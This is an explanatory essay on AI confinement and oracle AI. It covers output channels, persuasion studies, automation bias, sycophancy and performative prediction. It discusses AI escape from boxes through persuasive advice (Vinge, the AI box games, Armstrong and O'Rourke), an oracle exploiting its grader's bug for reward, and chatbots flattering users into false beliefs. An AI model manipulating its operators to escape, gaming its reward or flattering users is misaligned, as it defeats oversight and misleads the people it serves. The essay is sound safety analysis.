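# Why useful advanced AI needs channels to the world, and what that does to confinement

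## The argument and its premises

A medical AI system that reasons better than any doctor cannot cure anyone if it is sealed off from the world. Someone has to read its output and act on it, such as by making a drug, changing a dose or cancelling an operation. An old argument in AI safety starts from this fact. The channel that delivers the cure also lets the system influence the world, so an operator who wants the cure cannot close it. The rest of the argument is about developers, who compete with one another and get more out of their systems the wider they make that channel.

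Confinement means running a program so that it can affect or inform the outside only through channels its operators have allowed. An output channel is any path through which a system's behavior can change something outside it, including text that a person reads. The idea of confinement comes from computer security and originally had nothing to do with AI.

### Programs that leak

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data. The customer wants an answer, but does not want the program's owner to receive the data. The confinement problem is how to constrain the program so that it can transmit information only to the customer.

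This is hard because a program can leak data in so many ways. It can write a file where its owner will find it, or send the owner a message. It can hide data in the bill, which the owner has to see. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it is much harder. The program can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can pick up a slow, noisy signal by watching how fast things run. Lampson called paths of this last kind, which nobody meant for communication at all, covert channels.

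A program would certainly be confined if it made no calls on any other program, but Lampson judged this rule "quite impractical", since even the routine services of an operating system can carry a signal. He proposed instead that the caller fix in advance whatever the program feeds into the bill or the system load, and that the operating system enforce this by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity. Where enforcement used too many resources, the caller could accept some leakage and cap its rate. According to Purdue University lecture slides on Steven Lipner's 1975 comment on the problem, closing covert channels seems to reduce performance unreasonably. So people working on confinement were trading it against usefulness almost from the start.

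Lampson never tried to close the channel back to the caller, because the customer is paying for the answer. With a superhuman AI system, the worry is instead that the output might harm the caller. Lampson noted a version of this problem. A program may not perform as advertised, and he knew of no general technical remedy short of certifying it, though the customer would at least have the wrong outputs as evidence. That works for a payroll program, but a hospital that takes a superhuman system's advice about a drug nobody there understands might not recognise a wrong output for years, if ever.

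### From leaking programs to superhuman advisers

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge applied the word "confinement" to superhuman machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium. He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had suggested surrounding such machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and safely use their results. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" and gave a separate reason for each kind of confinement.

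He argued against physical barriers with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. At that ratio, a year of your time passes in about half a minute outside. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous model.

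Vinge had already made nearly the whole argument. But his thought experiment tacitly assumes that the prisoner wants to get out and understands the masters well enough to steer them, and neither follows from thinking fast. The point about competition is a prediction about what developers will do. Vinge supported it with a general observation that every advance in automation brings a compelling advantage.

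Later writers mostly discussed oracles, AI systems whose only permitted action is to answer questions. In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (2005) suggested that an oracle's goal might be to find the most accurate answer it could within five seconds, using only certain circuits and sources of information, and print ten pages. People could ask it for drugs to cure cancer, or for advice on how to build more ambitious AI. Bostrom was replying to Michael Wilson, who favoured oracles up to a point but warned that anyone who asks for a plan of action lets the machine optimise reality "using you as intermediary". Bostrom did not really dispute this, but argued that somebody foolish enough to ask an oracle dangerous questions would presumably otherwise build an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly.

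A more formal literature followed, including *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a survey of control methods. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He hoped only that it might delay the harm while people benefited from the system.

Discussions of oracles also refer constantly to tools and agents. A tool AI computes or advises while people decide and act. The standard example is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than its user does but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. The example comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the discussion post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces it. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving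 each one. Oracles and tools overlap a good deal, since an oracle serves as a tool when people weigh its answers before acting. People disagree about whether a capable enough oracle is already an agent.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses "confinement" only for measures built into the AI system, such as a metal box that blocks its radio emissions. It uses "containment" more broadly, to also include measures out in the world, such as enforcement. The argument here is only about confinement, so even if it succeeds, enforcement might still work.

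### The five premises

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The value of an AI system lies in changes outside it.
2. Those changes pass through its outputs.
3. If an output can change what people or machines do, then somebody or something can select that output for its effects.
4. Getting more value usually calls for outputs that are wider, faster or less supervised.
5. Competition rewards whoever widens them.

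Conclusion: the more useful the system, the weaker its confinement.

Premises 1 to 3 are conceptual, meaning they depend on what usefulness and output are, not on how any industry behaves. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, because any path by which a system changes something outside itself is an output channel, whether or not anybody planned it. A researcher who only studies the medical system's inner workings, and never lets it answer a question, has still opened an output channel. Premise 1 has some odd but minor exceptions. For example, a firm might profit just from announcing that it owns such a machine. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) describes the limiting case, an AI system shut inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks electromagnetic signals. The system's operators would forgo the enormous benefits they might have had from it.

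A sceptic should challenge premise 3, because it is only about what is possible, and an output that could be used to steer people may not be steering them. A simple route planner, for example, changes where many cars go, but it ranks routes by travel time without accounting for how drivers will react to the ranking. Influence becomes steering only if something selects outputs by their effects. This could be the system's objective, its training, or a user who asks for a particular effect.

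In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of answering, and whether it cares about them in the way the asker does. An oracle that ignores consequences will give the asker a ruinous plan without a warning, but one that considers them is choosing its answers partly for their effects, so the result depends on how it weighs those effects.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle picks one output from a list, that at least one output on the list would eventually lead people to release it, and that release earns the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an intelligent oracle picks that output. They acknowledge that the assumptions are pessimistic, but argue that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. This is a sensible way to design a safeguard, but it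 is not evidence that any actual system has such a reward.

Premises 1 to 3 therefore establish only that a system with no influence on the world has no use. The economic premises concern how much influence a useful system needs.

Gradually unsealing the medical system illustrates premise 4. If the system can only answer yes or no, doctors can ask only about drugs they have already thought of. If it can print ten pages, like Bostrom's oracle, it can propose a drug they haven't considered. If it can converse with them, it can find out what they misunderstood, and if it controls the dispensary, it can adjust doses overnight. Each step makes the system more useful but reduces human control. The word "usually" matters in the premise because, if a country can afford to manufacture only one of two vaccines, a single reliable bit about which one works could be worth more than volumes of medical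 text.

Premise 5 holds only if there are several developers, buyers who value wider access more than they fear it, and no rules that bind everyone. Vinge thought that rules would not help, because a law against such machines merely ensures that somebody else gets them first. He may be right, but the premise is a claim about behaviour, and evidence can refute it. One can accept the whole conceptual half of the argument and still reject Premise 5. For example, a government that owned the world's only superhuman medical system and had no rivals could restrict it to yes-or-no answers for as long as the government liked.

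In the conclusion, "weaker" confinement means confinement that rules out less. By definition, a system that acts only through allowed channels remains confined, however wide those channels are. A hospital that connects its system to the dispensary therefore hasn't breached the confinement, but has weakened it by allowing the system to do more.

### Escape and influence

A system escapes when it gains access or runs somewhere without its operators' permission. If the medical system copies itself onto the hospital's network through a software flaw, it has escaped without persuading anyone. If it stays confined but recommends a dose that is slightly too high, and a doctor follows the recommendation, the patient is worse off even though nothing has escaped. Stronger confinement would have stopped the copying but not the bad recommendation. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about perfect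 boxing: an AI that can affect the world only through its answers can still affect it.

Influence and escape can also occur together. Vinge's prisoner sends advice over a permitted link, and the advice leads the masters to release the prisoner. Much of the oracle literature concentrates on this combination, which is the most dramatic case. That focus can make influence look like a problem only when it leads to escape.

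A recent formal result shows why that is too narrow. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model an AI as an oracle that never escapes or lies and that advises a defender and an attacker with exactly opposed interests. In their simplest case, a treasure is in one of two places and each player searches one. A player who finds the treasure alone gets 1; otherwise each gets ½. With no advice, both average ½. If the oracle tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender's average rises to ¾, because the attacker still guesses wrong half the time. If the advice is public, both players search the right place and split the treasure, so the defender's average returns to ½.

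The main theorem concerns players who know all the payoffs but cannot always compute their best strategy. Suppose the AI publishes enough for the defender to work out the best mix of moves in every game. The attacker can read the same advice, work out the defender's mix, and see which replies do best against it. To find the right blend of those replies, the attacker only has to solve a set of linear equations, which computer scientists believe is easier than the original problem. The attacker can therefore find a best strategy too. So if both players receive the same advice, the AI cannot fully help the defender in every game and still leave the attacker without a best strategy in some game.

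The theorem assumes that the games are zero-sum, that the attacker can compute at least as much as the defender, and that the AI cannot tell who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which full disclosure fails but disclosing a well-chosen part of the truth gives the defender the greatest possible help and the attacker none. A useful answer therefore need not be equally useful to an attacker, and the harm a channel can do depends on what goes through it as well as on how wide it is.

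### Four properties of a channel

For that reason "wide" and "narrow" are too crude for comparing real systems. Four properties do better.

The first is how many bits the channel carries, where *k* bits select one of 2^*k* possible messages. The others are the stakes of the decisions the output informs, whether anyone or anything checks the content before use, and how often people use the channel. Four familiar kinds of system compare as follows.

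| System | Bits carried | Stakes | Check before use | Frequency of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no oracle | 1 per answer | Whatever the question makes them | Only where people can test the answer | Rare, if operators keep to that |
| Chatbot | Thousands per answer | Mostly low, now and then life and death | Whatever the reader bothers to do | Constant, with many people at once |
| Theorem prover | 1 if people see only "proved", far more if they read the proof | Mostly low, higher if the proof certifies software | A proof checker tests every step | As often as operators like |
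| Coding agent | Thousands to millions per task | Whatever the software controls | From approval of every action to none | Many actions per task |

A single answer from a yes/no oracle can have large effects, even though this oracle looks the safest of the four by bit count alone. For example, one answer could decide whether a hospital withdraws a drug that thousands of patients take. Repeated answers also convey more information. Twenty of them can select one of 1,048,576 messages, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that individually safe answers can be dangerous in combination.

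The number of bits is not much of a limit on a chatbot. A 500-word answer has about 3,000 characters, which a computer usually stores as 24,000 bits. English is predictable, so the answer contains several times less information than that, but there are still more possible answers than anyone could list and approve in advance. Any protection has to come from the reader's judgement, and people often ask chatbots about things they cannot judge.

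Coding agents vary widely in how tightly they are confined. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), some run each task in a separate cloud sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) with its own copy of the files and limits on network access. Others let the operator choose a permission mode, from approving every action to approving none. A sandbox helps prevent an agent from escaping, but it does much less to limit the agent's influence, because the user wants the code the agent writes and will run it outside the sandbox, where it can have real effects.

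The theorem prover is the most encouraging row in the table. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats such software as a limited oracle, which can influence the world only through its user. If people choose the theorem beforehand and a separate checker reports only whether the proof holds, the system has very little room to choose an output for its effects. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, accepts that this might be safe but questions its usefulness. It says the central difficulty of boxing is to find a channel that can't be used to manipulate the operators but still carries information important enough to change large events, and it identifies no way to save the world with a list of proved theorems. Saving the world is a very high standard, and many valuable things don't meet it. For example, a hospital would pay for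 a proof that a piece of its software can never deliver more than a set dose.

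## How advice acts on the world

An AI system that only produces text depends on people to act on what it writes. For example, a proof that a hospital's software can never exceed a set dose has no effect until somebody reads it and installs the software. The system can persuade people or give them a plan whose consequences they cannot foresee. If it advises enough people, a slight bias in its advice can affect millions of decisions.

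### Persuading the reader

Researchers can measure persuasion fairly directly by asking people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, opinion moved 9.4 percentage points towards the model's side compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

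Much of this power seems to have come from the quantity of information. The models did best when instructed to fill their messages with facts and evidence, whereas details about the person they were talking to added less than half a point. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. Under those instructions, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

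One part of the study put premise 3 into practice by selecting outputs for their effects. The researchers trained a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn they generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one that scored highest. Across the open models given this treatment, persuasion rose by 2.3 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points. The researchers hadn't asked for false claims here, and when they did tell a model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Perhaps accuracy fell only because replies weren't selected for it.

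A 9-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how large a shift a person could produce. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The best human persuaders could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | How much further AI moved it (points) |
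|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and had done an average of eight hours of paid research on them. Forty-three of them then came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

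When the models were limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, they did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Before that, the models had been writing 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. Cutting the length of each message by about four fifths and slowing it down reduced the effect on opinion by 4.2 points out of roughly 14, so a much narrower channel still carried most of the influence.

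The effects had mostly faded when the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In the same study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over a control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had any detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 people in the UK to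 sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. This suggests that studies of opinion are a poor guide to what an AI could get people to do.

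These experiments are evidence about what models can do. In each, a person told the model what to argue for, and the participants were paid to take part. Outside a paid survey, perhaps few people would sit through 14 minutes of dense argument about public policy with a machine.

Before such experiments existed, people often cited the "AI box" games, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI over a text link and sometimes persuaded a volunteer gatekeeper to let it out. These games are weak evidence about real machines or operators because there were only a handful of them, the players were self-selected, and the transcripts are unpublished.

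### Plans that nobody could have devised

A plan can do harm even if every sentence in it is true and the reader needed no persuading. Suppose a hospital asks its AI system for a drug against some cancer. The system searches through far more molecules than any chemist could and prints a recipe, and people do the rest. The hospital's chemists confirm that they can make the molecule, and its doctors test whether it shrinks tumours. It does, so they give it to patients, who are also exposed to any effects nobody thought to test for.

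In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky compares people using an oracle with politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they could never have invented. He worries that an oracle would make an existing problem worse. People already struggle to control the technologies they are clever enough to invent, and an oracle would let them pursue ordinary human strategies with powers no human could have devised. He doesn't say that people should stop using things they couldn't have made, and he doesn't think giving physicists the launch buttons instead would help.

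The first half of that claim has precedents. Around 1930, chemists who understood chlorofluorocarbons about as well as anyone alive introduced them as refrigerants because the compounds were neither flammable nor poisonous to people. Nobody worked out that they damage the ozone layer until the 1970s.

Testing can often substitute for understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anybody knew how it worked, and they could do so fairly safely because they could watch what happened to the patients. I think this holds for most drugs, because a hospital can try a drug on a few people first and stop if it harms them. It holds much less well for decisions that a country makes once, such as how to reorganise its banks, and a test only covers the outcomes that somebody chose to measure.

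An oracle that weighed consequences as its users do could warn them about effects they had overlooked. But Yudkowsky points out that such an oracle would also be able to identify the questions people should be asking, so it is unclear why anyone would restrict it to answering the ones they do ask.

### The people who run the oracle

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box*, regard the people running an oracle as its weakest point. Physical isolation can't protect operators from what they read, because their job is to read the oracle's answers and act on them. Operators also have their own ambitions and could use the oracle to pursue them. A hospital administrator who can ask for a cure can also ask how to ruin a competing hospital, and an honest oracle with no interest in escaping might give an excellent answer.

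They also argue that competition makes operators more careless. This differs slightly from premise 5, on which competitors widen the channel, because carelessness can add risk even if the channel stays the same width. A team that fears a rival will get there first has a reason to skip the second opinion, shorten the trial and act on the answer quickly, and each of those choices makes a bad answer more likely to get through.

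One of the more hopeful ideas in their analysis is that oracles limited to technical questions are safer, provided somebody can verify the limit. An answer about how a protein folds leaves little room for flattery or threats, and a laboratory can check it. Verification matters because a list of permitted questions restricts only what the operators ask. A system that knows a great deal about people might still take its readers into account when answering a question about proteins. We can be more confident about a program that has only ever processed protein structures, because it has had no data from which to learn about its readers.

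Even a verified limit to technical questions mainly guards against persuasion. It would still allow questions about how to design the cancer drug or a poison, since both are technical.

### One adviser for a billion people

An oracle in a sealed room has a few operators who can be selected and trained, whereas every user of a public chatbot decides alone what to do with an answer. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and CTV News had earlier reported that, by the company's count, more than two million businesses used its products.

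Scale matters because shared mistakes add up, while independent ones tend to cancel out. Imagine a million people who are unsure how to vote in a referendum. If each asks a different friend and follows the advice, and the friends are as likely to say yes as no, one side will typically lead by about 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. If they all ask the same chatbot instead, and its only effect is that one person in a hundred who would have stayed at home votes yes, then yes gains a lead of 10,000. That is ten times the effect the friends had, and none of the voters would have noticed anything odd about their own conversation.

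Chatbots seem to share at least one bias, a tendency to flatter their users. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science*, led by the computer scientist Myra Cheng, which found that chatbots tend to side with people who ask for personal advice, even when they describe harmful or illegal behaviour. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots that reviews this work, says the tendency appears in multiple models when researchers compare their advice with that of humans. This bias is a minor problem in one person's friend, but a more serious one if most people with a grievance consult chatbots that share it. Fortune (2026) reports researchers' concerns that flattering systems could confirm doctors' first hunches about a diagnosis and push political views further towards the extremes.

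A model's maker can correct a shared bias for everybody at once, which it couldn't do with a million separate ones, but somebody has to notice the bias first and want to remove it. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team has already found ways to make models less flattering, and that even having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

### From influence to harm

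A system can have all this influence without wanting anything. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 people in the UK a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The model's instructions specified qualities of the advice, such as how safe or practical it should be, but no particular decision to promote. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed hobbies. People were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as trivial advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said yes to please the researchers, but even a much lower figure would mean that people act on a great deal of the advice.

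Yudkowsky would object that an oracle must have goals, because it has to decide which lines of thought to pursue and which information to get. That may be true of a powerful enough system. But a goal of finding the right answer does not necessarily extend to what the reader does next, and the argument about influence holds either way.

Persuasive advice causes harm only if the system also has a bad goal or makes an error, or if its user is malicious. The fundraising experiment had none of these, and it raised more money for a children's charity. The same skills would work just as well for a fraudster, who wouldn't need the best model. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues selected a small open model's replies for persuasiveness. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat a version of GPT-4o.

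This list of causes is adequate only if its terms are read broadly. "Error" has to include a plan that leaves out a consequence nobody asked about, and "malicious" has to include users who are merely indifferent to everyone else. Even then, the list misses some cases, such as an accurate prediction of a bank run that comes true because depositors read it. Still, it shows where the argument from usefulness to danger needs more support. Usefulness implies influence, but how much harm follows depends on how often systems err and who uses them, and premises 1 to 3 cover neither.

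Luettgau and colleagues screened every message for harmful advice and found that, without the filter, 22 of their 2,302 participants (under 1%) would have received at least one potentially harmful message. They also cite surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice. If 20% of 1.2 billion people each had one such conversation, about 2.3 million of them would get a potentially harmful message at that rate. This is only a rough indication of the scale, since newer models may do better or worse and many of those people would ignore the message.

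Some people act on bad answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, found users who had adopted false beliefs endorsed by the AI, then ended relationships, moved home or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them kept these beliefs. Others sent personal messages the AI had drafted and regretted it; one said "it wasn't me". These cases show that the harm happens, but not how common it is, because the researchers could detect it only when users mentioned it in the same conversation.

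### Whether readers can refuse

People can still discount an AI's advice, compare it with other sources, or ignore it. About a quarter of the people who took their problems to GPT-4o did not follow its advice. *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment in which researchers varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when it was badly justified.

That experiment tested whether people notice bad reasons. False claims seem harder to spot. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in each conversation and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers barely correlated with how many of the claims were false (r = 0.05). Participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

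Professionals ought to do better, because they know the subject and can consult other sources. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that tested this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional resources as well as recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70% of participants chose to look at the recommendations.

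Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice had planted errors in only three, so the drop on those three was probably larger. The doctors had training, alternatives and complete freedom to ignore the machine, which are almost exactly the conditions that should protect people, according to the reply.

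The trial was small. Users would presumably soon stop trusting an adviser that is wrong half the time, but six cases gave the doctors little chance to find out how unreliable it was. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice does more good than harm overall.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. In some of them, an AI assistant listened in and suggested diagnoses. With the assistant, the doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. The researchers also ran the assistant silently in the background of the unaided consultations, to see how often doctors would make the same mistakes on their own.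 When the assistant was wrong, unaided doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see its suggestion. That difference could be due to chance, and one author works for the company that makes the assistant. But if both results are real, AI advice improves doctors' diagnoses on average but also leads them to repeat some of its mistakes, and a hospital might reasonably accept that tradeoff.

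Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The best evidence for the reply comes from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers compared clinical notes written with and without a chatbot's help to see whether it had changed doctors' decisions. They could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. The doctors may have thought for themselves, or the chatbot's output may have mostly matched what they would have written anyway.

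Comparing sources also works less well when the sources share a bias. Someone who suspects a chatbot of flattery and asks a second chatbot may be flattered again. An honest colleague is a better check, and so is a textbook if it covers the question.

That condition is a problem for the medical system that reasons better than any doctor. In the studies that scored doctors' accuracy, the researchers already knew the right answers, and the doctors could in principle have reached them unaided. Nobody has run such a study on questions that only the machine can answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

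## Predictions that change what they predict

An adviser can change the odds of an event by predicting it, even if the adviser makes no errors, has no goals and never serves anyone malicious. For example, depositors who read that a bank will probably fail may withdraw their money, which makes the failure more likely.

Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is one that performs an act, such as making a promise. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of credit scoring, in which applicants rearrange their finances to suit the lender's model for predicting defaults, and the model stops working. Another review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), finds the effect wherever predictions concern people, and notes that changing the outcome is sometimes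 the purpose of the prediction. For example, a hospital estimates a patient's risk of an illness so that doctors can prevent it.

A self-fulfilling prediction becomes true because people learn of it and act on it, and a self-defeating one becomes false in the same way. It can be hard to tell in advance which kind a forecast will be. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, odds that make a candidate look certain to win can keep that candidate's supporters at home or motivate the other side. Nobody has cleanly measured the size of these effects, because donors and journalists also respond to polls and to each other.

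### Forecasts that stay true once announced

A predictor that takes account of its own influence needs an answer that will still be right after people have read it. Let A be the background facts, B the event in question and *p* the probability that the predictor announces. The answer is self-consistent if

P(B given A and answer *p*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point.

Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic. If the forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. Every forecast is therefore wrong. This depends on the government reacting abruptly. If the true probability changes smoothly with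 the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point.

Often, several different predictions would each come true if announced. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an oracle how likely a start-up is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money the start-up raises and how hard everyone works. Announcing a probability of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct, but 0.8 is unstable, because a slightly lower forecast would start a slide to 0.1 and a slightly higher one would start a climb to 0.9.

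All three answers are honest and accurate. But answering 0.1 will probably cause the company to fail, answering 0.9 will probably save it, and the founder's question doesn't determine which answer to give. Choosing one is therefore an action that affects the company, even if the predictor isn't trying to persuade anyone.

If developers train the predictor by grading its forecasts against events, the grading can end up determining that choice. They usually use a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster who cannot influence an event gets the best expected grade by reporting its true probability. One such rule penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

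*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this guarantee fails once the forecast influences the event. In one of its examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the AI announces a probability *p* of a run, the true probability becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Some possible announcements compare as follows under the squared penalty.

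| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

No announcement has a lower penalty than the last one. An AI trained purely for accuracy would therefore do best by declaring a run certain, which almost guarantees one. It has no goal concerning banks and gains only a better grade from the collapse. Announcing a 10% chance of a run would have been honest and would have given the bank a 90% chance of avoiding one.

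Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, including some with only one fixed point. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules whose highest-scoring forecasts are as close to honest as they like. They prove this is impossible for questions with three or more outcomes. Some training methods avoid the problem. If developers repeatedly retrain a predictor on what followed its last forecast, and it treats those events as given each time, it settles at or near a fixed point. It is then honest, but which fixed point it reaches may depend on where it started.

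### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a way to grade a predictor without rewarding it for its influence. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only in the cases where nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

1. Operators ask for some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle outputs a number *o*.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure event" E occurs, and nobody ever sees *o*. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and grades the answer.
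3. If E does not occur, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read *o*.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, *o*), where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − *o*)².

The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, whatever that answer is. Its expected reward is therefore the probability of an erasure multiplied by its average score when one occurs. In erasure cases nobody sees *o*, so it cannot influence F, and the guarantee behind proper scoring rules holds again. Over these cases, the average penalty under the squared rule is the variance of F plus the squared distance between *o* and the mean of F. The oracle can change only the distance, which it reduces to zero by answering with the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

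Everitt, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) drew this as a causal diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*. When developers grade a system against events that it influences, a path runs from its answer through the world to its reward. If a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the prediction could scare the company into bankruptcy and earn the system full reward. In the counterfactual design, no such path runs through the actual world, so the system has no incentive to influence events this way.

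This works only if the automatic grader is secure, because the grader still receives the answer whenever there is a reward. If some string of characters could exploit a bug in the grader to record a perfect score, that string would be the oracle's best answer to every question, and people would receive it whenever there was no erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke promise safety only if the oracle cannot manipulate the grader.

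They also warn operators not to put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle's answer would then describe a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer. The grader also needs an outcome to measure, so a hospital that asks whether a treatment will work gets a useful answer only if it actually tests the treatment in the erasure cases, without the oracle's advice.

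Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a toy problem with 26 fictional companies, whose profits range from 0 to 25 if nobody sees a forecast. When the public sees one, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on the erased cases. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not on published forecasts.

Suppose a company would earn 6 if the oracle stayed silent. The network learns to make the counterfactual forecast of 6, and once that forecast is public, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-consistent forecast *x* must equal what the company earns after the forecast is published, so *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 10.5.

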